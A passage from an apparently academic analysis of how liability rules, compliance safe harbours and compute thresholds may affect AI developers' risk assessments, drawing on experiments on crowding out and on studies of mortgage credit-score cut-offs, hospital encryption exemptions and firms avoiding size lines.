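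An assessment leaves records that a claimant's lawyer may obtain. This did not matter in the original example, where the developer fixed every danger it found. But suppose the developer uses the ordinary assessment, which misses one dangerous model in five, and a court would find negligence four times in ten. Doing nothing costs the developer 4. Assessing costs 3.2, made up of 2.4 for the work and repairs and 0.8 in expected liability for missed models, so the developer assesses. If the test records contain a note expressing concern that would make a negligence finding certain, the expected liability rises to 2 and the total to 4.4, and the developer does better not to assess. A negligence rule that treats failure to test as careless would restore the incentive to assess, because doing nothing would then cost 10. So would a legal requirement to assess, with an effective penalty above 0.4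 for not doing so.

All these calculations assume that the developer knows the odds of danger. In practice, it has to estimate them before deciding whether to pay for an assessment, and it may estimate badly. A fully liable developer that puts the chance at one in a hundred expects to lose 1 by doing nothing and 2.05 by assessing, so it does not assess, even if the true chance is one in ten. Shavell extends his analysis to a case where the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not. Companies that underestimate the danger then take even less care under liability, which strengthens the case for a regulatory minimum.

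A threshold could reduce assessment even if it gives developers no legal defence. If managers take training compute below 10^26 operations as a sign that their model is safe, they may lower their own estimate of the risk from one in ten to one in a hundred and stop assessing, although their liability has not changed. Economic theory cannot predict whether managers think this way.

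## Laboratory experiments on minimum requirements and vague rules

In the economic models, a developer weighs what a requirement costs and has no feelings about it. Real people may take a requirement as an insult, or as a sign of how much effort is enough. An engineer who would have spent a week looking for hazards might stop after two days once a rule requires one day. Economists call it crowding out when a requirement, payment or fine displaces effort people would have made voluntarily. Crowding out is hard to observe in ordinary life because nobody knows what the engineer would have done without the rule. In a laboratory, researchers can impose a minimum on some people and not others, then compare the two groups.

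### A minimum and the effort above it

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, used a game between a principal and an agent. The agent chooses a level of effort, which costs the agent money and earns money for the principal. Before the agent chooses, the principal can either impose a minimum or leave the choice free. Agents made less effort on average when the principal imposed a minimum, whereas purely selfish agents would have made more, because they would make no effort if left free and exactly the minimum otherwise. Falk and Kosfeld attributed this result to agents feeling mistrusted. The "hidden costs" in the title are the voluntary effort that the principal loses by imposing a minimum.

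A minimum can lead some agents to give less and still raise the average, depending partly on how high it is. In an invented example with ten agents, four would give nothing if left free, three would give 20 and three would give 40, an average of 18. If the principal imposes a minimum of 10, the four selfish agents rise to 10, but three of the others, one who would have given 20 and two who would have given 40, take offence and drop to 10 as well. The average falls to 15. If the minimum were 20 and the same three agents took offence, the average would rise to 22. A low minimum is riskier because it gets little from the selfish agents and lets the offended ones reduce their contributions by more.

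Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 students, using the low and medium minimums from the original. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but the costs were usually too small to significantly undermine the minimum's incentive. Falk and Kosfeld's main practical warning therefore received little support. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, a replication database entry, classes the outcome as mixed.

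Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which described workplaces and asked people how motivated they would be. Their answers resembled those in the original study, but their behaviour in the game did not. To find out why, the researchers ran the game with another 228 participants and paid everyone a flat fee, whatever they chose. This time the hidden costs did significantly outweigh the benefits. People apparently resent a minimum more when they are imagining their reaction than when their own money is at stake. This is a reason for caution about surveys and consultation responses in which AI developers predict that detailed requirements would make their staff less conscientious, because even sincere predictions may be too pessimistic.

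As with a compliance defence, the overall effect of a minimum depends on how many developers would have done little without it. Some of the people who assess AI models may also be the most easily discouraged. Herz and Zihlmann (2024) found that intrinsically motivated workers reduced their performance more than others when an employer monitored them, and many safety researchers presumably chose their field because they care about it.

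### Who imposes the minimum

The principal in Falk and Kosfeld's game singles out one agent, and the agent knows it. A statute that applies to every developer above 10^26 operations is less personal. Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of control*, examined whether this matters. In their explanation of hidden costs, which differs a little from Falk and Kosfeld's, the agent infers from a minimum what the principal expects, and an agent who would feel guilty about disappointing the principal gives that much and no more. They conjectured that people see a minimum as more legitimate if it isn't aimed only at them, or if it protects something that already belongs to the principal. In their experiments, hidden costs were lower in both cases.

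A law on catastrophic risk seems to meet both conditions, because it applies to a class of companies and protects people's lives and property instead of extracting a favour from the developer. The working paper *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* provides similar evidence. It uses a three-player game in which the principal can limit how far an agent repays an investor's trust. Control had hidden costs even though the principal and agent stood to gain from the same choices, but these costs were smaller when the principal controlled the agent through impersonal rules.

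Agreement may also help. Kessler and Leider (2012) found that a minimum often did not reduce effort when both sides had agreed on it. The frontier AI statutes leave much to such self-commitment, since a large developer in California writes the framework it must then follow. Resentment is therefore an unlikely reason for a company to examine its models less carefully under these laws. The guilt explanation is more worrying because it doesn't require anyone to feel insulted. A team may take ten statutory topics as what society expects, cover them in good faith and do no more.

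In another version of the game, an outsider with no share of the proceeds sometimes decided whether to impose the minimum. Agents made about the same effort under the outsider's minimum as under the principal's. But they made more effort when the principal chose not to impose a minimum than when the outsider made the same choice. They seemed to be rewarding the principal's trust more than they were punishing control. A legislature is more like the outsider, so it probably can't count on developers repaying its restraint with extra testing.

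### Precise and vague wording

All these games compare a definite minimum with no minimum, but the alternative in AI law is often a duty of reasonable care, which is still a requirement. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, compared definite rules with vague standards. The two had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms, and their effects differed only when they interacted with those norms.

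The form of a law may not determine conduct by itself. A reasonable-care duty could work differently in an industry where developers routinely test for biological risks than in one where hardly any do, because people may look to their peers to decide what "reasonable" means. A numerical rule needs less interpretation, but it can affect what people think is acceptable. Lane and colleagues (2023), cited in *Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025), found that laws can change social norms, particularly when they define a legal threshold for behaviour. If so, a compute threshold might gradually lead developers to believe that models below it need no special attention.

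People can bend vague rules in their own favour. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, call the room for interpretation "wiggle room". They found that people use it to break rules opportunistically, and that ambiguity also erodes social norms. The erosion of norms is the more serious result for a standard of care. If some people interpret a vague duty to suit themselves and others notice, the shared understanding that gave the duty its content begins to weaken.

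In Calfee and Craswell's model, an uncertain standard can lead people to take either too much care or too little. The experiment by Molleman and colleagues gives evidence that ordinary people take too little. It is weaker evidence about a company with lawyers, an insurer and a large damages award to fear, which might read an ambiguous duty conservatively. The experiment also doesn't show that precise rules are safe. A person who would twist a vague rule may also look for the exact limit of a clear one, and greater compliance with a rule's wording can hide reduced attention to its purpose.

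### Whether people look before they act

Effort is only a rough measure of risk assessment, because a developer can work hard on the safeguards a law lists without ever asking whether its model has a dangerous capability they don't address. Hoeft and colleagues came closer to measuring risk assessment by testing whether people would find out how their choice affected someone else before making it.

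The experiments tested an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On the economic view, a person treats a rule as one consideration among others and weighs the drawbacks of breaking it against the rest. Raz argued that a rule from a legitimate authority is an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to reopen the question. A driver who treats a limit of 50 km/h this way doesn't ask whether 60 would be safe on an empty road, and may not ask whether 50 is safe in fog.

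In the experiment, one player, the dictator, chose between option A, which paid the dictator 6 tokens, and option B, which paid 5. Each token was worth 10 cents. The payment to a second player, the recipient, depended on the dictator's choice and a computerised coin toss. In half the cases, the recipient got 1 token under A and 5 under B, so the two players' interests conflicted. In the other half, the recipient's payments were reversed, and A was better for both. The dictator didn't know which case applied, but could press a button to find out before choosing.

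In the summer of 2017, Hoeft and colleagues recruited 784 people in the United States as dictators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They gave 258 people no instruction about which option to choose, 260 a written request to choose A, and 266 a written request to choose B. The requests included no justification, no threat of a penalty and no instruction on whether to look first. They came with a reminder that people were free to ignore them.

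Without a request, 32% of dictators looked up the effect on the recipient, compared with 25% with either request. So about a fifth of the people who would otherwise have looked did not. The effect is small and only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.04). The researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance, which was common at the time but makes a borderline result less convincing.

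The two requests reduced looking by the same amount, which Hoeft and colleagues regard as evidence for Raz's view. Under an economic model, people asked to make a sacrifice would look more, since they have more reason to check that it is worth it. But the comparison had a statistical power of only 0.52, little better than an even chance of detecting a difference. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that being told what to do reduces looking than that it does so regardless of what people are told.

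Their regression estimates make it possible to work out what people did next.

| | No request | Asked to choose A | Asked to choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the effect on the recipient | 32% | 25% | 25% |
| Chose A, among those who did not look | 86% | 97% | 35% |
| Chose A, among those who learned that it hurt the recipient | 11% | 18% | 4% |
| Chose A, among those who learned that it helped the recipient | 97% | 97% | 79% |

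Most people who didn't look did as they were asked, and most who looked acted on what they found. Of those asked to choose A who then learned that it would hurt the recipient, 82% chose B. Part of this difference may arise because people who look differ from those who don't, and each group that looked had only 30 or 40 people. The request still influenced some people who looked. Among those asked to choose B who had learned that A was better for both players, 21% chose B anyway, compared with 3% of those who had received no request.

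The request to choose B is more instructive for a law that lists safeguards. If the dictator hasn't looked, the recipient can expect 3 tokens from either option, so choosing B costs the dictator a token without helping the recipient on average. Yet 65% of the people who didn't look chose B. By the figures in the table, this request cost the average dictator about 0.4 tokens. The average recipient's payoff also fell, from about 3.55 tokens with no request to just under 3.4, because fewer dictators had found out which option would help. Similarly, a company could spend heavily on a prescribed safeguard without helping the public if it never checks whether the safeguard suits its model.

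Hoeft and colleagues cite an older experiment with a similar lesson. Participants in Pingle (1997) searched for the best level of output in a simulated production problem, and authoritative advice led them to make worse decisions.

### How much the request mattered

Charging dictators to look had a larger effect than the requests did. About half could look for free, and the rest had to pay a tenth of a token, or one cent. The fee reduced the share who looked from 37% to 18%. Hoeft and colleagues found no sign that the fee changed the effect of the requests. If developers behave like these participants, making an assessment cheaper might do more to encourage it than the choice between a rule and a standard. However, a one-cent fee in a seven-minute task is far smaller than the cost of testing a frontier model.

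Without a request, only a third of people in this game looked, even though looking was free and took one click. The request lowered that share by 7 percentage points. The design comes from an experiment by Dana and colleagues (2007), who found that people used "moral wiggle room" to avoid behaving generously. Choosing not to know is the simplest way to create that wiggle room. Later researchers disagree about how robust this finding is, and Grossman (2014) found that it depends on how the experimenter offers the choice. Still, we can't assume that people investigate conscientiously when no rule interferes.

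Other participants may punish ignorance, as some courts would. According to Hoeft and colleagues, Bartling and colleagues (2014) found that people who stayed ignorant escaped punishment for behaving selfishly but were punished for staying ignorant.

The experiment does not compare a rule with a standard, because both requests name an option and a person can obey without pressing the button to look. A request to "choose whatever is fair to the other player" would have been an open standard, which nobody could follow reliably without pressing the button. A request to press the button first would have been a bright-line rule that directly required assessment. Either might have raised the share who looked above 32%, but the results don't show which would have raised it more. The amended RAISE Act and the European duty to evaluate models resemble the request to press the button more than the request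 to choose A. A developer below a compute threshold is more like the dictators who received no request, unless its managers read the threshold as permission to go ahead.

A real law could have a larger effect, because a legislature has more authority than a researcher paying people an average of $1.16, and it doesn't remind companies that they are free to disobey. But the effect may also be smaller, since a developer that looks for risks may avoid an accident that would ruin it, whereas the dictators had nothing to gain financially from looking. Looking also gave the dictators a definite answer at once, while a test for biological-weapons capability can take weeks and still leave the company unsure.

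Each participant in these experiments decided alone, whereas companies divide such decisions among several people. The lawyer who interprets the statute may never speak to the engineer who designs the tests. Hoeft and colleagues note that people tend to behave more selfishly when they share responsibility, but leave open whether sharing it would also make them more likely to follow a rule without looking. A company can also employ someone whose whole job is to look, which no participant could do.

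## Natural experiments with safe harbours in lending, data security and medicine

Mortgage lenders employ underwriters to check an applicant's income, debts and payment history and decide whether the applicant is likely to repay. Since the mid-1990s, many lenders in the United States have used fixed credit-score cut-offs to decide how closely to examine applicants. Databases hold the details of millions of American mortgages, so researchers can compare borrowers on either side of a cut-off to see whether lenders examined one group less carefully.

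### Borrowers at 619 and 621

The usual American credit score is the FICO score, which software from the Fair Isaac Corporation calculates from a person's credit history. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower chance of missed payments. The score doesn't include income or assets, so an underwriter has to check those separately. By the early 2000s, most large lenders to riskier borrowers treated 620 as a dividing line.

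A borrower who scores 621 is practically the same risk as one who scores 619, and the number of people at each score changes smoothly across the population. If loans just above 620 turn out clearly different from loans just below it, the likely cause is something that lenders do differently at 620. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. They fit one smooth curve to the results below the cut-off and another to the results above it, then measure the gap where the curves meet. In symbols,

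Y = α + β · T + f(s) + T · g(s) + ε

Y is the outcome, such as the share of loans that default, and s is the score's distance from 620. T is 1 if the score is 620 or more and 0 otherwise. The curves f and g both equal zero at the cut-off, α is the level of Y just below it, and ε is random error. β is the size of the jump in Y at the cut-off.

The method works only if borrowers cannot manipulate their scores to land just above the cut-off and nothing else that affects the outcome changes at that score. Even then, the result applies only to cases near the cut-off.

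In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) used the method to study securitization, the practice of pooling loans and selling them to investors. Investors who buy a pool see each borrower's credit score and loan terms, but not the underwriter's judgment of how stable the borrower's income will be. A lender that expects to sell a loan pays to investigate that stability but passes on most of the risk, so it has less reason to investigate. Keys and colleagues argued that investors bought loans more readily when the borrower's score was above 620, and that this gave lenders less reason to check those borrowers.

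Keys and colleagues examined more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors. Their main results concern "low-documentation" loans, for which the lender had collected little or no proof of income. They found about 110% more of these loans just above a credit score of 620 than just below it. Interest rates and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house hardly changed at the cut-off. Yet the loans just above 620 were 10–25% more likely to default within two years, even though the borrowers had slightly better scores. About 5% of all these loans defaulted, so the difference was between half a percentage point and one point.

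To check that 620 was special, Keys and colleagues tested every other score as if it were the cut-off. The jumps at 620 were far outside the usual range for other scores. The timing of defaults also fits their account. Lenders had to take back any loan that defaulted within its first three months, and default rates on the two sides of 620 began to diverge about four months after the loans began.

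For fully documented loans, Keys and colleagues found a similar cut-off at 600, with twice as many loans just above it as just below, but no significant difference in defaults. They reasoned that once a lender has proof of income on file, less depends on the underwriter's unrecorded judgement.

### Where the 620 cut-off came from

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, traced the cut-off to guidelines on examining borrowers that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers of American mortgages, wrote in the 1990s. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac told lenders to give borrowers with scores above 660 a "basic" review and those between 620 and 660 a "comprehensive" one. Below 620, lenders were to be "cautious" and carry out "a particularly detailed review" of the borrower's credit history. Both companies would still buy a loan below 620 if the review supported it.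 Lenders had agreed by contract to follow the guidance and risked losing the companies' business if they ignored it.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also built the cut-offs into their underwriting software. If the program returned "approve", the lender usually granted the loan without further checks. If it returned "refer", an underwriter collected more information and sometimes interviewed the applicant in person. Lenders used the same programs for jumbo loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, so the cut-offs spread to those loans too.

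A sensible lender might use such a cut-off even for loans it planned to keep. Bubb and Kaufman show this with a model in which every detailed review has a fixed cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that each loan is for $200,000, that a borrower who defaults repays nothing, and that a review costs $1,000 and exposes half of the people who would default. Each review of a future defaulter then saves an average of $100,000, so reviewing an applicant is worthwhile if the chance of default is above 1%. More generally, a review pays when

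(1 − x) · s > c

where x is the chance that the borrower will repay, s is the chance that a review exposes a future defaulter, and c is the cost of the review as a share of the loan.

Applicants with a predicted default risk just above 1% get a review, which screens out half of the future defaulters and leaves a default rate of about 0.5%. Applicants just below 1% get no review and default at a rate of nearly 1%. The safer-looking group therefore defaults almost twice as often, even though the lender bears every loss itself. We should expect a jump in defaults like this wherever a lender saves its effort for the riskier cases.

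### Whether ease of sale changed at 620

The share of loans that lenders sold can help distinguish the two explanations. If lenders relaxed because they could sell loans more easily above 620, that share should rise there. Keys and colleagues had shown that the number of sold loans doubled, but their main data left out the loans that lenders kept. Suppose lenders made 100 loans at 619 and 200 at 620, and sold 90% of each group. The number sold would double from 90 to 180, but the share sold would be the same.

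Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans of both kinds. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from 23.2%. The share of loans that lenders sold did not rise with it; the estimate was a 0.6-point fall. At 660 the default rate rose by 2.1 points, from 15.3%, and the share sold again barely changed. These default rates are much higher than those Keys and colleagues found, partly because Bubb and Kaufman followed each loan for three years, in many cases into the housing crash. They also found jumps in lending and defaults at 620 among fully documented loans, so full documentation may offer less protection than the earlier results suggested.

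Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, defended the original explanation for low-documentation subprime loans. They reported that securitization affected screening through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. An earlier draft of the paper argued that Bubb and Kaufman hid the effect by combining two separate markets, one supplying loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other to private investors.

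Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, answered that the markets overlapped. Of the loans in their sample that were small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, 18% had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. The cut-off also remained in use for loans made in 2008 and 2009, after private investors had almost stopped buying. They also thought some of the effects in the reply were too large to believe. In one lender's data, a 1.7-point rise in the share of loans sold was supposed to explain a 10-point jump in defaults.

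Georgia passed a law against abusive lending in 2002, and New Jersey passed a similar one. Investors became reluctant to buy loans from those states until the legislatures softened the laws. Keys and colleagues reported that the differences at 620 shrank while the strict laws were in force and then returned, which suggests that sales to investors caused them. But the laws also regulated lending directly. Georgia's, for example, required counselling for borrowers before some loans. Bubb and Kaufman found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold, so the change at 620 may have had another cause.

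Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case about where the cut-off came from, because the 1995 letter plainly instructs lenders to look harder at loans below 620. Some of Keys and colleagues' own evidence also fits this explanation. They quote the website of a subprime lender, Advantage Mortgage, which required a second review for every loan below 620.

Both sides agree that lenders examined borrowers less closely just above the credit score cutoff. Bubb and Kaufman point out that the share of low-documentation loans rises abruptly at scores of 620 and 660, where lenders became more willing to go without proof of income.

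### Effort on both sides of a line

The gap at 620 is a difference between two groups of borrowers under the same rule, so it doesn't show how carefully lenders would have examined either group without a cut-off. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had found that borrowers scoring 620 or less made up a very small share of all borrowers but about half of eventual defaults. They introduced the cut-offs to improve underwriting by focusing attention on those borrowers.

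Suppose an underwriter has 100 hours for 100 applicants and spends an hour on each. With a cut-off, she might spend four hours on each of the 20 riskiest applicants and 15 minutes on each of the other 80. She still works 100 hours and may well prevent more defaults, but a regression discontinuity analysis would show a large drop in care at the cut-off. An AI company that moved its testers from a model just below 10^26 operations to one just above it would produce the same pattern, whether or not it did less testing overall.

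Lenders' use of the software is more worrying. Under Freddie Mac's guidelines, they were still supposed to do a basic review for scores above 660 and a comprehensive one for scores between 620 and 660. In practice, they usually stopped once the program returned an "approve". They were using a filter as an acceptance test, even for jumbo loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not buy.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, reported that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. This is weak evidence that rules displace lenders' own care, because it relies on the same disputed explanation of credit-score cut-offs.

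No statute set the 620 cut-off, but mortgage contracts gave lenders something like a safe harbour. The buyer of a loan could make the lender take it back if the underwriting had broken the buyer's standards, so following those standards gave the lender some protection. After the financial crisis, Congress wrote an actual safe harbour into mortgage law.

### The qualified mortgage

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, through a rule that took effect in January 2014, requires a mortgage lender to make a "reasonable, good faith" determination of the borrower's ability to repay. This is an open standard. A lender can try to meet it by verifying and considering eight factors, including income, employment, other debts and credit history, but a borrower may still argue in court that part of the assessment was unreasonable.

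The Act also created a safe harbour for "qualified mortgages". To qualify, a loan could not take the borrower's total monthly debt payments above 43% of monthly income or have certain risky features, such as interest-only payments or a term longer than 30 years. If the borrower sued, the lender could defeat the claim by showing that the loan qualified. For loans with unusually high interest rates, meeting the same conditions gave the lender only a rebuttable presumption that it had complied.

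A lender making a qualified mortgage still had to verify the borrower's income and debts, but the safe harbour spared it from defending its judgement that the borrower could afford the loan. In this respect, the mortgage law is more like a statute that lists required tests for an AI model than one that exempts the model from testing.

In *Regulating Household Leverage*, DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2020) studied how lenders responded to the 43% line. Loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy were temporarily exempt from it, so the line mainly affected jumbo loans. To measure the rule's effect on interest rates, they compared jumbo loans above and below 43% before and after it took effect. They used the exempt loans as a further check and to estimate how many jumbo loans lenders would have made at each debt level without the rule. Their full sample contained about 1.2 million loans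 from 2010 to 2015.

Interest rates on jumbo loans above the 43% line rose by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. The number of loans changed much more. About 15% of the loans that lenders would otherwise have made above the line disappeared, and another 20% moved to 43% or just below. About two-thirds stayed above the line, where lenders continued to rely on their own assessment under the open standard. A safe harbour can therefore attract a lot of business without eliminating the market outside it.

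Lending fell about ten times more than borrowers' usual response to such a small rise in interest rates would explain. DeFusco and colleagues concluded that many lenders must have withdrawn from these loans. The fall was much larger among lenders that relied on brokers and other outside firms to collect borrowers' documents than among lenders that did their own checking. Lenders that relied on outside firms would have had to defend their assessments in court with paperwork that somebody else had prepared.

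Lenders reacted this strongly even though no borrower had yet sued under the rule when DeFusco and colleagues wrote their 2019 draft. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which wrote the rule, had estimated average damages of almost $30,000 for a borrower who sued within three years and more than $50,000 for one who sued over a foreclosure. It considered such lawsuits unlikely and expected the liability to add only 3 to 10 basis points to lenders' costs.

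DeFusco and colleagues cite Gissler and colleagues (2016), who found that some lenders reduced their lending to heavily indebted borrowers before the rule existed, while they waited to learn where the threshold would be. Calfee and Craswell's model allows for this extra caution under uncertainty. But avoiding risky loans is different from examining them more thoroughly. A vague duty of care could likewise lead an AI developer to delay a model without learning much about it.

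The 43% line did not separate safe loans from dangerous ones very well. In loans from 2005 to 2008, DeFusco and colleagues found little sign that jumbo borrowers above 43% defaulted more often than those just below it, though they did find a difference when they included smaller mortgages. They estimate that applying the rule to the whole market before the crisis would have reduced the five-year default rate by about 0.2 percentage points for loans made in 2007 and 2008. As many as 24% of the 2007 loans defaulted. The estimate is projected from old loans and does not measure how loans performed after the rule took effect.

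*Ability to repay a mortgage*, by Frame, Gerardi and colleagues, reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to reconsider the debt-to-income ratio, which it had come to doubt as a test of whether someone can repay. Legislatures writing AI laws face a similar problem when they use training compute as a test of risk.

These figures don't measure whether lenders became less careful with borrowers below 43%. A lender that once questioned a borrower at 41% closely might have stopped, because the answers could no longer affect its liability for the ability-to-repay determination. Researchers would have to examine loan files, or compare defaults among borrowers below 43% before and after 2014, to find out.

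### Encryption and lost hospital records

In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) study whether encryption reduces data breaches. They begin with a case from August 2006, when a thief stole a laptop from a nurse's vehicle in Detroit. It held the names, social security numbers and medical details of 28,400 patients. The hospital had encrypted the records so that nobody could read them without a key, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

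By the end of 2008, most American states required organisations to notify people after losing their personal data. Many states exempted encrypted data. In California and Texas, the exemption applied even if the thief also had the key, while in New York and Michigan it did not apply if the key was compromised. The California and Texas exemption is a simple safe harbour, because a hospital that installs encryption software avoids the duty to notify however careless its staff are with their passwords.

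Miller and Tucker followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. They used an annual survey to identify which hospitals used encryption, and took data on breaches from the Open Security Foundation, a volunteer organisation that collected reports from the news and public records. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a breach that became public. After adjusting for hospital size, computer systems and other differences, they found that encryption was associated with an increase of about 0.4 percentage points in the chance of a publicised breach.

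That comparison could be misleading, because hospitals with especially valuable data might be more likely both to install encryption and to suffer breaches. Miller and Tucker therefore used the state exemptions as an instrument, something that pushes people towards a choice without otherwise affecting the outcome. An exemption gave hospitals a reason to encrypt that was unrelated to how attractive their data were. After the laws passed, the share of hospitals with encryption rose from 38% to 52% in states with a blanket exemption, and from 50% to 54% in states whose laws had no such exemption.

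With this method, encryption increased the chance of a publicised breach by about 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9), a large effect against an average of 1.9%. In their simpler analysis, Miller and Tucker linked encryption to breaches from lost equipment and employee fraud, but not to theft. There were few breaches of each kind, so this breakdown is much less certain than the overall result.

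Miller and Tucker suggest that staff may take less care of a laptop when they believe nobody else can read its contents, and that managers may neglect controls on which employees can open patient files. They call this explanation speculative because they had no data on how staff behaved. They also suggest that hospitals that encrypt their records to gain a legal exemption may do it less thoroughly than hospitals that want to protect the data. If so, their method overstates the effect of encryption in hospitals that adopt it to protect data.

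Publicised breaches are also an imperfect measure of harm. A lost laptop counts as a breach even if nobody reads the files, and encryption may well have prevented harm in such cases. The way breaches come to light could distort the results too. A notification law makes breaches easier for volunteers to find, so Miller and Tucker repeated the analysis without the 39 cases that appeared in official state databases. The estimate fell only slightly, to 1.2 points. An exemption might instead have kept some breaches out of the news, in which case the true increase would be larger.

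The 1.5-point figure is the effect of encryption on hospitals that adopted it because of an exemption. The exemption itself had a much smaller effect, because most hospitals would have made the same choice without it. Miller and Tucker estimate that an exemption increased the chance of a hospital using encryption by about 11 percentage points. Multiplying the two figures gives an increase of roughly 0.17 points in the yearly chance of a breach, from 1.9% to just under 2.1%.

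Even this calculation assumes that an exemption affects breaches only by persuading hospitals to encrypt. If it also made managers less careful at hospitals that already used encryption, because losing a laptop no longer meant writing to thousands of patients, Miller and Tucker's method would attribute some of the damage caused by the exemption to the software. They sensibly tested the instrument in states that excluded hospitals from the notification law altogether, and found that an encryption exemption brought no extra rise in adoption there. This supports the link between exemptions and encryption, but does not rule out a direct effect of exemptions on how careful managers are. These data cannot isolate that direct effect, which is the most interesting quantity for anyone studying safe harbours.

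### Diligence and its results

An AI developer's risk assessment corresponds to an underwriter's questions or a hospital's checks on who can open a file. These studies mostly observed what happened after those questions and checks.

| Study | Line or exemption | What the researchers observed | How closely this measures diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and colleagues | Credit score of 620 | Defaults within two years | Indirectly, since defaults also depend on borrowers' luck and the economy |
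| Bubb and Kaufman | Credit scores of 620 and 660 | Defaults, the share of loans sold, and the share with little proof of income | Fairly directly, through the missing proof of income |
| DeFusco and colleagues | Debt payments of 43% of income | Interest rates and the number of loans on each side | Hardly at all, since this shows which loans lenders made but not how they checked them |
| Miller and Tucker | Exemption for encrypted data | Breaches that became public | Indirectly, and only where a breach came to light |

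Researchers can use outcomes to measure diligence when failures are common. Thousands of borrowers default every year, so a modest drop in screening eventually shows up in default rates. Catastrophes from AI models should be far too rare for this to work. A developer could halve its testing for biological risks and go years without an accident. For AI, the nearest equivalent to missing proof of income would be a missing test, so researchers would need to know which hazards companies on both sides of the legal threshold looked for, how long they spent on them and what they left out.

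Counting a developer's tests would not be enough on its own to show how well it assesses risk. Lenders verified the income of every borrower with a qualified mortgage, but that alone does not show whether they thought about what the numbers meant. Similarly, a hospital's report that it uses encryption does not show how much of its data is encrypted, which the survey behind Miller and Tucker's study did not cover.

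### Cybersecurity programmes and clinical guidelines

Some safe harbours try to reward diligence more directly. Ohio passed a law in 2018 that gives a business a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach if its written cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. These frameworks generally expect an organisation to assess its own risks, so a business that only buys encryption software would have trouble claiming the defence. The business gets more certainty than it would under ordinary negligence law, but it can't be sure of the protection until a judge has decided whether its programme reasonably conforms.

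To learn whether such a law makes businesses more careful, a researcher would have to compare their risk assessments before and after it took effect. Breach figures would be a poor substitute, because they depend partly on how many attackers are active in a given year. Businesses that claim the defence may also have been more careful before the law existed.

Medicine has a comparable choice between an open standard and a rule. Malpractice law generally requires a doctor to provide the care a competent colleague would have provided, and a court decides what that was after a patient has been harmed. A guideline safe harbour would protect a doctor who had followed a published clinical guideline. For instance, a guideline might list the tests to run on a patient whose chest pain might be a heart attack. A doctor who ran all of them could rely on the guideline if the patient later sued.

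But a guideline applies only once the doctor has identified the patient's condition. If she mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and follows the indigestion guideline perfectly, the safe harbour should not protect the mistaken diagnosis. A legislature can limit the protection to treatment and leave diagnosis under ordinary malpractice law. A safe harbour for AI developers could likewise protect a company that ran the listed tests for a known hazard, while leaving it answerable for hazards it never looked for.

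## Studies of firms that stay below a regulatory size line

The lenders and hospitals in those studies gained protection by meeting a condition. If a law applies only above a certain size, a company can also escape it by staying below that size. AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have two such lines, one for training compute and one for revenue. Economists have studied how companies respond to size lines in accounting, banking and merger law.

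### Estimating how many firms avoid a line

Researchers test whether companies are avoiding a size line by estimating how many would have been close to it anyway. They count companies in narrow size bands, fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the line, and extend the curve through the bands near it. If there are more companies than expected just below the line and fewer just above it, some are probably avoiding the line.

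Suppose a safety law applies to firms with 100 or more employees. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Employees | Firms expected from the curve | Firms observed |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 51 | 51 |
| 98 | 50 | 58 |
| 99 | 49 | 71 |
| 100 | 48 | 26 |
| 101 | 47 | 39 |
| 102 | 46 | 46 |

There are 30 more firms than expected with 98 or 99 employees, and 30 fewer with 100 or 101. This suggests that 30 of the 95 firms that would have had 100 or 101 employees stayed below the line. The estimate assumes that the number of firms would change smoothly with size without the law, and that the law does not affect firms far from the line. Researchers can check the first assumption by looking at years before the law took effect, or at sizes where no rule applies.

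The count doesn't show how the 30 firms stayed small. Some may have turned down work and others hired contractors whom the law doesn't count. The count also doesn't show whether the firms' workplaces became more dangerous.

### The $75 million line in accounting law

After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires a company's managers to assess the internal controls meant to catch errors and fraud in its accounts, and requires an outside auditor to report on them. Of the rules discussed here, Section 404 comes closest to a duty to assess one's own risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed it for companies with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of a company's shares, excluding those held by managers, directors and large shareholders. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies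 below that line from the auditor's report.

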